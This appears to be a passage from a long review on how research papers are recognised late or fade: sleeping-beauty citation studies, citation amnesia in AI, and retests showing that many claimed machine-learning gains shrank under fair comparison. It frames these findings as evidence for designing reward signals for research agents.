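Some late awakenings would happen by luck. A simulation in *A mathematical theory of citing*, in which scientists choose their references at random, produced a convincing sleeping beauty. Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations among the physics papers in their data while keeping the order of dates. The highest $B$ this produced was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scores 1,722. A second simulation, in which papers with many citations attract more, also fell well short of the real range. Luck can probably explain the mild cases, but the extreme ones seem to need another cause.

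One cause may be that a paper finds new readers in another field. About 80 percent of the top thousand papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. The top 15 are mostly in chemistry and physics, and many describe methods or materials that a later field needed. For instance, citations to William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began to climb in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene.

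Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis is sixth on the list, with a $B$ of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. The method summarises data with many variables by finding the few directions in which the data vary most, and it is a standard tool in machine learning. Harold Hotelling developed and named it in 1933, and it was in routine use decades before 2002, so the paper's late awakening doesn't mean the idea was recognised late.

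These awakenings may also partly reflect changes in the literature. Eleven of the top 15 papers awoke between 1997 and 2007, when the literature was growing and moving online, which made old papers easier to find and produced more new papers to cite them. $B$ does not correct for this growth, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages or disciplines may be problematic.

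### The case that late recognition is rare

Wolfgang Glänzel, a bibliometrician in Leuven, and his colleagues take the opposing view. In *Better Late Than Never?*, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 until 2000. A paper counted as late if it had at most one citation in its first three years or, by a stricter rule, at most two in its first five. Under either rule, it then had to collect at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. Sixty papers passed the looser rule and 16 passed the stricter one.

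Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index and had spent years collecting cases of delayed recognition, came to agree. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) put the rate at 1.3 per 10,000 papers and wrote that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

The 1980 data also give a rough estimate of how often ignored ideas turn out to be good. Among papers with no citations in their first five years, only 0.3 percent had more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25 percent of all papers. If more than 15 citations counts as success, an agent that backed these initially uncited papers at random would be right about once in 330 tries.

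Of the 15 papers that Glänzel and colleagues examined closely as examples of late recognition, one had actually been recognized early. This 1980 paper on statistical models for psychologists looked neglected because they had counted citations only in the natural sciences. Social scientists had cited it frequently since 1981, and more than 2,000 times by 2000.

### Why the counts disagree

The length of the observation period explains part of the disagreement. Glänzel and colleagues followed their papers for 21 years. The shortest sleep among the top 15 papers of Ke and colleagues was 46 years, so a 21-year study would have ended before any of them was recognized. The same problem affects the larger study, whose data end in 2011. For about 2 million of the papers with a positive $B$, citations hadn't yet fallen to half of their peak, so their scores could still have risen.

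The treatment of early citations also matters. Glänzel and van Raan set a fixed limit, such as two citations in five years, while $B$ compares early years with the later peak. A paper that goes from 4 citations a year to 25 never counts as asleep under van Raan's rule, but it gets a positive $B$.

*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) applied several definitions of late recognition to the same papers. It started with more than 2 million computer science papers and kept the 178,383 that had at least 20 citations by 2011. It counted a paper as a sleeping beauty if the paper's yearly citations, after smoothing, stayed below 20 percent of their peak for its first ten years. This definition gave 5,086 cases, while two earlier ones gave 38,570 and 169,209.

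The two definitions mostly pick out different papers. Only 465 of Dey and colleagues' 5,086 papers are among the 38,570. They say their definition is simply stricter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a stricter version of the same rule would select only papers from the 38,570.

| Study | Papers examined | Quiet period | Later success | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues, strict | about 450,000 from 1980 | at most 2 citations in 5 years | 50 citations and 10 times the journal's average | 16 (1 in 28,000) |
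| van Raan, deep sleep | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | at most 1 citation a year for 10 years | more than 20 citations in the next 4 years | 48 (1 in 21,000) |
| Glänzel and colleagues, loose | about 450,000 from 1980 | at most 1 citation in 3 years | 50 citations and 10 times the journal's average | 60 (1 in 7,500) |
| van Raan, both depths | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | at most 2 citations a year for 10 years | more than 20 citations in the next 4 years | 359 (1 in 2,800) |
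| Dey and colleagues | 178,383 with 20 or more citations | under a fifth of the peak for 10 years | no further condition | 5,086 (1 in 35) |

The last row differs so much mainly because it leaves out papers with fewer than 20 citations. The 5,086 cases are about 1 in 400 of the 2 million papers in the original collection. Most papers never become important, early or late, so a rate based on all papers will always look small.

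For a reward signal, the more useful rate is the share of important papers that were recognised late, which can be roughly estimated for computer science. About a quarter of the sleeping beauties (1,270 papers) had at least 100 citations, as did just under 11 percent of the whole sample (about 19,600 papers). On this definition, about 6 or 7 percent of computer science papers with at least 100 citations had a slow first decade, and a signal based on early citations would undervalue them. That share is far higher than 1.3 in 10,000, though some of these papers had as many as 50 citations in their "sleeping" decade.

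### What woke the computer science papers

The sleeping beauties in computer science usually introduced a general method. Algorithms and theory accounted for 32 percent of them, and scientific computing for 19 percent. Dey and colleagues looked for each sleeping beauty's prince among the papers that cited it within three years of its awakening, and chose the one most often cited alongside it.

The study describes two routes to recognition. Sometimes a later paper extends the method, and the extended version becomes popular in the same subfield. In other cases, people in another subfield find a use for the original method. A 1973 paper described the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden causes behind a series of observations. Its "prince", the paper that brought it attention, was a tutorial on using models with such hidden causes for speech recognition. Most of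 the sleeping beauties eventually drew citations from five to seven subfields. Seventy-seven drew citations from only one subfield, and about three quarters of those papers were in natural language and speech.

It can be hard to tell which paper led researchers to start citing a neglected one. Garfield's 1955 paper proposing a citation index had few citations until about 2000. Dey and colleagues attribute the rise to Jon Kleinberg's 1999 paper on ranking web pages, while Ke and colleagues attribute it to Garfield's own later articles, which Kleinberg and others had cited.

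At least one of the computer science cases appears to be a mistake. "An architecture for differentiated services", a paper on managing internet traffic, is listed with a publication date of 1978, but the document of that name came out in 1998. If the database had the same wrong date, the paper would have seemed to go uncited for its first twenty years. Such errors are probably rare among all papers, but a search for unusual citation histories will tend to pick them out.

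### Spotting them early

Dey and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which papers would become sleeping beauties. It used 14 features, including the authors' earlier citations, the place of publication and the range of subfields citing the paper. They tested it on 2,300 sleeping beauties and 2,300 other papers, all published between 1960 and 1980. Using only information available in 1980, it found 45 percent of the sleeping beauties, and 73 percent of the papers it picked were sleeping beauties. With information up to 1995, these figures rose to 65 and 80 percent.

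The classifier's picks would be right less often in the full sample than in this test, because half of the test papers were sleeping beauties, compared with 2.85 percent of the full sample. Among 10,000 papers drawn from the full sample, about 285 would be sleeping beauties. At the 1980 error rates, the classifier would find about 130 of them and wrongly pick about 1,600 other papers, so only about 7 or 8 percent of its picks would be right. That is still better than picking at random, which would be right less than 3 percent of the time.

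By 1980 the oldest papers in the 1980 test had been out for twenty years, although Dey and colleagues describe the test as a prediction made immediately after publication. The most informative feature was how widely a paper's citations were spread across subfields, which no one can know for a new paper. The sample also included only papers that would have at least 20 citations by 2011, and someone choosing among new papers doesn't know which ones those will be.

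### Machine learning and LSTM

No one appears to have published a census of sleeping beauties in machine learning alone. The closest figures are those for machine learning and pattern recognition in the computer science study. That subfield had about 260 sleeping beauties, or 5 percent of the study's total. They made up 0.23 percent of the subfield's papers, a lower rate than in the more mathematical parts of computer science, such as algorithms and theory (0.69 percent).

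We can't learn much about the famous cases from that row, however, because the data stop in 2011, the year before AlexNet. A paper whose citations first surged in 2013 would count as an ordinary paper or be missing from the sample. The larger study by Ke and colleagues has the same end date.

A more recent study in statistics, *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024), ranks 300 papers by a measure of this kind and gives Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso as a typical sleeping beauty. The lasso fits a model while setting many of its coefficients to exactly zero, and it is common in machine learning. The ranking covers only the 300 papers with the most citations in their peak year, so it can't be used to estimate how common late recognition is among all papers.

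Whole research topics, as well as individual papers, can be recognized late. *Can We 'Feel' the Temperature of Knowledge?* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tracked 16 topics, each consisting of an influential paper and everything that cited it. Some developed slowly for up to 20 years before surging, which the researchers attribute largely to sudden enthusiasm for a whole domain, such as artificial intelligence. If they are right, a late rise in a paper's citations may reflect interest in its field more than interest in the paper itself.

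The 1997 LSTM paper is the natural candidate for a sleeping beauty in machine learning. In an account published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that by the end of the 2010s it was getting more citations a year than any other computer science paper of the 20th century. *Science's Golden Oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) reports that LSTM came tenth in an analysis, commissioned by *Nature*, of all the references in papers from 2023. The 2015 paper on residual networks came first and the 2017 Transformer paper came third, and neither was recognized late.

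Calculating $B$ for LSTM would require its citation counts for every year from 1997 to its peak, and these accounts give only isolated figures. The result would also depend on the database. LSTM's citations for 2023 ranged from 2,394 to 12,355 across the three databases in the *Nature* analysis. $B$ could change a lot if a database missed a larger share of citations in some periods than in others, but it would hardly change if the share were the same every year, because the early counts and the peak would shrink in proportion.

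### Do AI researchers forget older work?

A sleeping beauty is recognized only if researchers cite it long after publication, and AI researchers now cite mostly recent papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The share of references that were at least ten years old rose to about 30 percent in 2014 and fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021. The paper raises the possibility of "citational amnesia", a failure to cite enough relevant good work from the past.

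Other parts of AI show the same change. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of a reference fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 9.5 to 5.9 in computer vision. In one branch of mathematics it rose from 14.9 to 17.2. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to fast progress, with results going out of date sooner and many more new papers to cite. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022.

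Arithmetic supports part of this explanation. The average paper is 20 years old in a field whose output has long grown by 5 percent a year, but only 5 years old in one that has grown by 20 percent a year. Authors who picked references at random from everything in print would therefore cite much newer work in the faster-growing field, even if they had forgotten none of the older work. A constant growth rate also keeps the average age constant, which may be why the figures for AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2022.

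Wahle, Ruas and colleagues dispute this in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). They studied 20 fields and found that many had begun to cite less old work, with the largest fall in NLP. To allow for growth, they divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. The fall in NLP was still 10.4 percent, compared with 12.8 percent before the adjustment.

This adjustment can't rule out growth as the cause, because growth itself lowers the adjusted figure. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while the average reference stays 8 years old, the adjusted figure still falls by a quarter.

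Wahle and colleagues make a better argument from the history of computer science. From 2000 to 2010, the number of papers and the age of references both rose. In the following decade, the number of papers kept rising but the age of references fell. Growth alone therefore doesn't determine how far back authors cite, though older papers were also becoming easier to find online during the first decade.

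The newest figures are lower still, but they come from narrower groups of papers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that the average reference in 2025 papers on reward models was 3.6 years old, compared with 5.0 years in papers on evaluation metrics, a closely related and older topic. The paper treats this as further evidence that reward model researchers overlook earlier insights, though part of the difference may be due to reward models being a newer topic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that references in industry-funded papers became steadily younger between 2018 and 2022, but it does not identify the cause.

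Forgetting and fast progress both lower the average age of references, so that average can't distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure forgetting directly, because someone would have to judge which uncited papers were relevant and good. A fair test would ask experts to read a sample of recent papers and find older work that the authors should have used.

### What citation counts miss

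Reference lists record what authors chose to cite, which can differ greatly from what they used. For example, Garfield's 1955 paper proposed the citation index, and by the 1960s his company was selling one. For most of the decades in which the paper counts as unrecognized because it was rarely cited, researchers were using the kind of index it had proposed.

Success can reduce an idea's citations. Once a method is in standard textbooks and software, most users see no need to cite its source. Few people who train a neural network today cite anyone for backpropagation. Other users cite a popular later version instead of the original, which Schmidhuber has long complained about.

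Authors also cite papers they haven't read. Kieron Burke co-wrote a 1996 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons in materials, which was the fourth most cited reference of 2023. He told Van Noorden that he doubts many researchers read the original. They cite it to specify which approximation their software used. That is a sign of usefulness, but the count rises with every paper that reports using the approximation, whether or not the result leads to further research.

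Some citations are never credited to the right paper because the reference contains an error. Glänzel and colleagues found that 25 of the 138 citations to one of Glänzel's own articles had a wrong page, year or author. Several incorrect references to the papers recognized late in their study appeared repeatedly, and they suspected that researchers had copied them from other people's reference lists.

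## How often did celebrated machine learning results fade?

A high citation count shows that people noticed a result, whether or not it was right. A typical machine learning paper introduces a method and reports that it beats older methods on a benchmark. In the past decade, several groups have retested whole sets of such methods under equal conditions, and much of the reported progress shrank or disappeared. A reward signal based on early scores or praise would have credited these methods with gains they didn't have.

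A celebrated result can fade in four ways. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce it. They may reproduce it but find that a carefully tuned older method does just as well. The gain may appear only in the inventors' own code or on their own tasks. Or the result may be correct, and useful until something better replaces it. In the last case, the result usually deserved its early reward, but in the other three the reward was too high.

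### Results that others could not reproduce

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, could be reproduced. They searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 long papers that used deep learning to give each user a ranked list of suggestions. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code and at least one of its data sets, and they gave authors 30 days to answer a request. Only 7 of the 18 passed.

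A paper with a true result could fail this test because its data belonged to a company or because its authors had released only a bare outline of the program.

Researchers can also try to rebuild a method from the paper alone. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of how well AI agents reproduce machine learning papers, cites a long-running effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 percent) without using the authors' code. The agents it tested reproduced results considerably less often when they had no code.

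Even with the code, two runs of the same program can give different results, because training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied four popular algorithms that learn to control simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed enough to give a p-value of 0.0016 on a standard statistical test. A paper that presented the groups as two different algorithms could have reported a significant improvement. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one example shows that seeds can produce a false improvement but not how often they do.

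Results also depended on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the TRPO algorithm with the same network and settings. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

The study also found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, DDPG had the highest average score, followed by ACKTR, PPO and TRPO. On the other three tasks compared, the order was reversed. An author who reported only one task could make either DDPG or TRPO look like the best of the four. The study measured this variability but did not check individual claims of improvement, so it does not show how many methods performed as well as claimed.

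Reinforcement learning later became a common way to train language models to reason, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines pitfalls and reproducibility in that research. Chance is a serious problem in this research because the benchmarks are small. Developers often tested their models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be about 9 percentage points. A gain of 5 points in a single run would therefore be weak evidence of better reasoning.

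### Results that lost to a tuned baseline

Every learning method has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Inventors adjust their own method many times while developing it, but may run the older method for comparison with whatever settings they inherited. The comparison then partly measures how much work went into each method.

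Claimed improvements to GANs, the paired networks that learn to produce images, are an early example. After the original 2014 paper, researchers proposed many new loss functions (measures of the error that training tries to reduce). Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared two losses from the original paper with five newer ones on four image datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters for each loss on each dataset, then retrained the best version 50 times. Most losses reached similar scores, and a weak one could beat a good one if it was tuned more. They found no evidence that any newer loss consistently beat the better of the two originals.

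The Wasserstein GAN, one of the newer losses, had a lower average score than the better version of the original GAN on all four datasets. The score measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0). The finding of no clear winner is a fair summary of the seven losses together, but it may understate how well the Wasserstein GAN did.

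In language modelling, the older method did better than two newer ones. By 2017, papers had reported better results for both newer designs than for the LSTM, a network with a built-in memory that dates from 1997. People had designed one of them, the recurrent highway network, and a reinforcement learning system had found the other, known as NAS (for neural architecture search), by trying thousands of designs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three with an automated program, which needed about 1,500 trials for a single LSTM design. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

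| Design | Earlier published result, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

These models all had between 24 and 28 million parameters. Tuning improved every design, but the LSTM most, probably because the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them. On a third data set, the LSTM and the highway network nearly tied. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM.

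The NAS result is especially relevant to research agents, because a learning system found the design by optimizing for a score on the Penn Treebank benchmark. On that benchmark, a one-layer NAS network almost matched a one-layer LSTM of the same size (59.7 against 59.5). On Wikitext-2, which the search did not use, the gap grew to 3.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that the search may have fitted the design too closely to Penn Treebank, though they tested only one depth of NAS network.

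Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the methods from the seven reproducible recommender papers with the settings that the original researchers had found best. They then tuned several simple methods, such as suggesting items that similar users had liked. In six of the seven cases, the simple methods often did better. The seventh paper's method beat them, but did not consistently beat a tuned linear model. On one data set, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural method. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

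Weak baselines can persist for years because researchers copy old numbers instead of rerunning old methods. This happened in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together for image search. The contrastive loss of 2006 pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Many later papers reported more than twice its accuracy. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low figures for the old method to a 2016 paper that had used only a small share of the available pairs. From a batch of 32 images, it would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later authors kept citing its numbers.

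Some papers also compared results from a better network with earlier figures from a worse one. Many reported the best score reached on the test images at any point during training. That has the same effect as the AI models' repeated training runs in Owen and Bye's experiment.

Musgrave and colleagues retested two methods from 2006, including the contrastive loss, and 12 newer ones, using the same network and tuning each method carefully. Accuracy hardly rose with the year of publication. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss's top match was correct for 68.1 percent of images, more than for any newer method. On cars and shop products, the best newer methods beat it by about 3 or 4 percentage points.

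### The same problem with optimizers in 2025

The most expensive part of building a language model is pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. An optimizer is the rule that changes the network's connections during training, and the usual choice is AdamW, an improved version of Adam. Many papers have reported that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

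*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that several papers claiming speedups over AdamW had run it with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so an untuned baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold gain.

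They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. To calculate a speedup, they compared the amount of text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. If a new optimizer needs 10 billion words and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No rival's speedup was greater than about 1.4, and the best rivals' speedups fell to about 1.1 on the largest models. At that size, models trained with the best rivals also did no better on average than those trained with AdamW across ten benchmarks.

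Even a speedup of 1.1 saves 9 percent of the training text, or about $9 million on a $100 million training run if cost rose in proportion. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, used a variant of Muon, one of the faster optimizers in the study. But Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their smaller models and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Their experiments stopped at 1.2 billion, so they can't confirm this prediction. The next section examines whether small experiments can predict results at large scale.

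Careful retests can also produce different results. At about the same time, Semenov and colleagues published a comparison that ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text processed before each change to the network. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

### Gains that appeared only in some code or tasks

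A method may beat a well-tuned baseline in its inventors' experiments and still fail elsewhere. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested this for changes to the Transformer. Researchers had proposed many in the architecture's first three years, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them.

The team, then at Google, rebuilt the proposals in a single codebase and tested 51 variants. They pretrained each variant and measured it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained each one separately to translate English into German. Fifteen of the 51 had a lower final pretraining loss than the original Transformer, some by very little. Most of the useful changes were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

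Mistakes in rebuilding the methods could have produced this result, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Poor settings might also have explained it, because every variant used the same hyperparameters, so they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the original Transformer's 2.182 after the same amount of training.

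"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" concluded that many modifications probably don't transfer between codebases and tasks. The evidence is indirect, because the study ran all the variants in only one codebase. Testing the same methods in a second codebase would show whether methods do better in the code where their inventors developed them, or whether the inventors who used Google's code had better ideas.

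Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six modifications beat it by more than chance would usually explain.

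With 19 comparisons, though, some useless modifications may pass by luck. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

After a correction for this, only two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

The correction may have been too strict. Seven promising modifications, including some that had missed the stricter threshold, trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The comparisons share a single baseline run, so an unusually weak baseline run would make all seven look good. Still, the differences are several times larger than the chance variation at the smaller size. Requiring the stricter standard for a reward would probably have excluded some real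 improvements.

The choice of measure mattered too. One modification, sigmoid attention, had a loss only 2.4 percent worse than the baseline's, but its average benchmark accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. A reward based on loss would have penalized an agent only slightly for choosing this modification.

These studies disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they thought a useful change should not depend much on tuning. Zhao and colleagues kept them fixed so that differences in tuning would not be mistaken for differences between the methods. Wen and colleagues tuned every method separately because they found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Fixed settings test whether a user can add a method to an existing system without much work, while separate tuning tests how well the method can perform. A method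 may do well on one test and badly on the other, so someone designing a reward signal has to decide which property to reward.

### Correct results that something better replaced

The tuned LSTMs of Melis and colleagues set records on both Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. These results lost their importance without anyone having to show they were wrong. The Transformer paper came out the same year, and by 2021 Narang and colleagues were describing the Transformer as the default design for processing sequences. Diffusion models similarly overtook GANs in image generation.

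A retest can't detect this kind of fading, because the old method still gets its old score. Detecting it requires tracking what researchers use over time, and no one appears to have counted how many sound results were overtaken in this way. In reinforcement learning terms, an overtaken method earned reward for as long as people used it, and its return also includes anything it contributed to its successor. A reward signal based only on current use would wrongly give no credit to such a method, or to most past technologies.

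### Capsule networks

Capsule networks attracted much attention at first, but later work made little use of them. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known version in 2017. In an ordinary network, each unit outputs one number, which might indicate how strongly it detects an eye. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, which can also describe the eye's position and angle. A procedure called dynamic routing then gives more weight to parts that fit together, such as eyes and a mouth positioned as they would be on one face. Researchers hoped this would let the network learn to recognise objects from new angles with fewer training images.

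In the first results, capsule networks matched the best methods on simple image tasks with fewer parameters and coped better with shifted or rotated images, according to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023). *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (Nair, Doshi and Keselj, 2021), a report dated December 2017, notes that the idea had "made news" but also mentions doubts about whether the networks would work as intended, because most of the tests had used MNIST's handwritten digits.

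Later tests weakened the main claims about capsule networks. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, split the design into five components and measured the effect of each. Dynamic routing, which many people had considered essential, could make the network less robust to changes in the image, and a simple convolutional network did better. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a finding that every routing procedure proposed until then had performed worse than uniform or random routing. Mitterreiter and colleagues write that, despite major efforts, nobody had made the original design work on data sets of a more realistic size. They argue that doing so is probably impossible, because the network does not form the hierarchy of parts and wholes that motivated it.

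Many people tried to extend capsule networks, and direct tests found that their central mechanism did not help. One could argue that nine years is too short to know the outcome, because convolutional networks waited 23 years after a working demonstration, but LeCun's convolutional networks were reading cheques for banks during that wait. A reward based on the attention capsule networks received in their first year would have been high, and nothing found since then justifies it.

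### Why these studies don't give a failure rate

The counts from the retests look bad when they are side by side.

| Study | Methods retested | How many held up |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 4 reinforcement learning algorithms | No count; results varied with seed, code and task |
| Lucic and colleagues | 5 newer GAN losses | None consistently, by their own assessment |
| Melis and colleagues | 2 newer language model designs | None beat a tuned LSTM overall |
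| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 recommender methods, from 18 papers | 1 beat the simple methods |
| Musgrave and colleagues | 12 newer metric learning methods | Small gains at best |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 Transformer variants | 15 had a lower loss; about 5 gave a meaningful gain, according to Zhao and colleagues |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers | Several were faster than AdamW, but none by a factor of 2 |
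| Zhao and colleagues | 19 Transformer modifications | 2 after correction, of which 1 also trained at the larger size |

Averaging these figures would be misleading, because researchers tend to retest areas where they already suspect a problem, and a study that confirmed every earlier claim would probably be harder to publish. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 well-known results would fail a retest. If researchers check only the 50 that look most doubtful and 40 fail, the published failure rate will be 80 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

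The way a study selects methods can also favour successful ones. Zhao and colleagues say that their set is neither random nor complete. They included only methods that they had enough information to rebuild and that someone had already tested on a fairly large model. Less well-documented methods might have done worse.

The recommender study comes closest to a proper sample, because it began with all the relevant papers its search found. But 11 of the 18 were untestable, so the failure rate is almost unknown even in this one small field. It would be 33 percent (6 of 18) if all 11 untested methods would have beaten the simple ones, and 94 percent (17 of 18) if none would have.

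The rate also depends on how failure is defined. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 13 of 19 modifications (68 percent) failed to show an improvement by the ordinary standard. The number rises to 17 (89 percent) after correcting for multiple comparisons, and to 18 (95 percent) if training must also be stable at the larger size. Under a different definition, the optimizers that turned out to be 1.1 times as fast as AdamW would count as successes, even though their inventors had promised more.

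Most of the retested methods were also never famous. Many had appeared at good conferences, but few had attracted as much attention as capsule networks. The failure rate for celebrated results could be higher or lower than the rate for published results in general.

A usable estimate would require retesting a random sample of papers against a standard of success fixed in advance. With 200 papers, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points. People have rarely had time for this, but AI agents could make it practical if they become reliable at reproducing papers without the original code.

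### What can come of a faded result

A method that fails as an improvement may still contain a useful idea. Musgrave and colleagues retested the N-Pairs loss of 2016, which did slightly worse than the 2006 contrastive loss on birds and cars and slightly better on products. As a contribution to metric learning, it deserved little reward. But the same formula, under the names InfoNCE and NT-Xent, became important in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled images. Later researchers may not have taken the formula from the 2016 paper, but its importance in their work shows that a fair test on one task can miss most of an idea's value.

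Capsule networks may also have useful parts. Gu and colleagues found that some components made the networks more robust, while dynamic routing and one other component could be harmful. A single reward for the whole design would not separate the useful components from the harmful ones, which is another example of the structural credit assignment problem.

The retests also helped to identify lasting ideas. Two of the changes that did well for Narang and colleagues in 2021 were SwiGLU, a replacement for the ReLU, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of scaling the numbers inside the network. By 2026, both were so common that Zhao and colleagues included them in their unmodified baseline. Mixture of experts also did well in the 2021 test and was later used in very large models. The 2021 study may have encouraged some of this adoption, but its results were a better guide to later use than the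 inventors' own claims, since nearly all of the inventors had reported improvements.

One weakness of the argument that failed work leads to useful work is that almost any large body of research will eventually produce something useful. To justify rewarding a faded result, its defenders would have to show that it led to more than the same people would have achieved by working on something else. The harm from faded results is easier to see. Musgrave and colleagues point out that when a reported gain doesn't exist, the theory that explains it must be wrong too, and later researchers may build on that theory. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues concluded that research on recommender systems had partly stagnated despite its many new papers.

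## Can small experiments show which ideas will matter at large scale?

Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, so its developers can afford to do it only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Developers therefore test ideas on small models and use the best ones in the large model. This works only if the ideas that do best in small models also do best in large ones. One reason for doubt is that in the optimizer comparisons of 2025, the best rivals' advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. A small test can also undervalue an idea whose benefit grows with scale, or reject one that hurts small models but helps large ones.

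### A gain that depends on compute

Compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations to reach a loss that a Transformer reaches with 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, the Transformer's gain is 3. People often quote such a figure as if it were a fixed property of the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute instead. For an old method $A$ and a new method $A'$, the gain is the function $f$ that satisfies

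$$L_A(C) = L_{A'}\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)$$

where $L_A(C)$ is the loss that method $A$ reaches with compute $C$. If $f$ is the same at every $C$, one cheap test is enough to measure it. If $f$ rises with $C$, a cheap test understates what the method will be worth later. If $f$ starts below 1, the new method loses the cheap test altogether.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed hundreds of published models and put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

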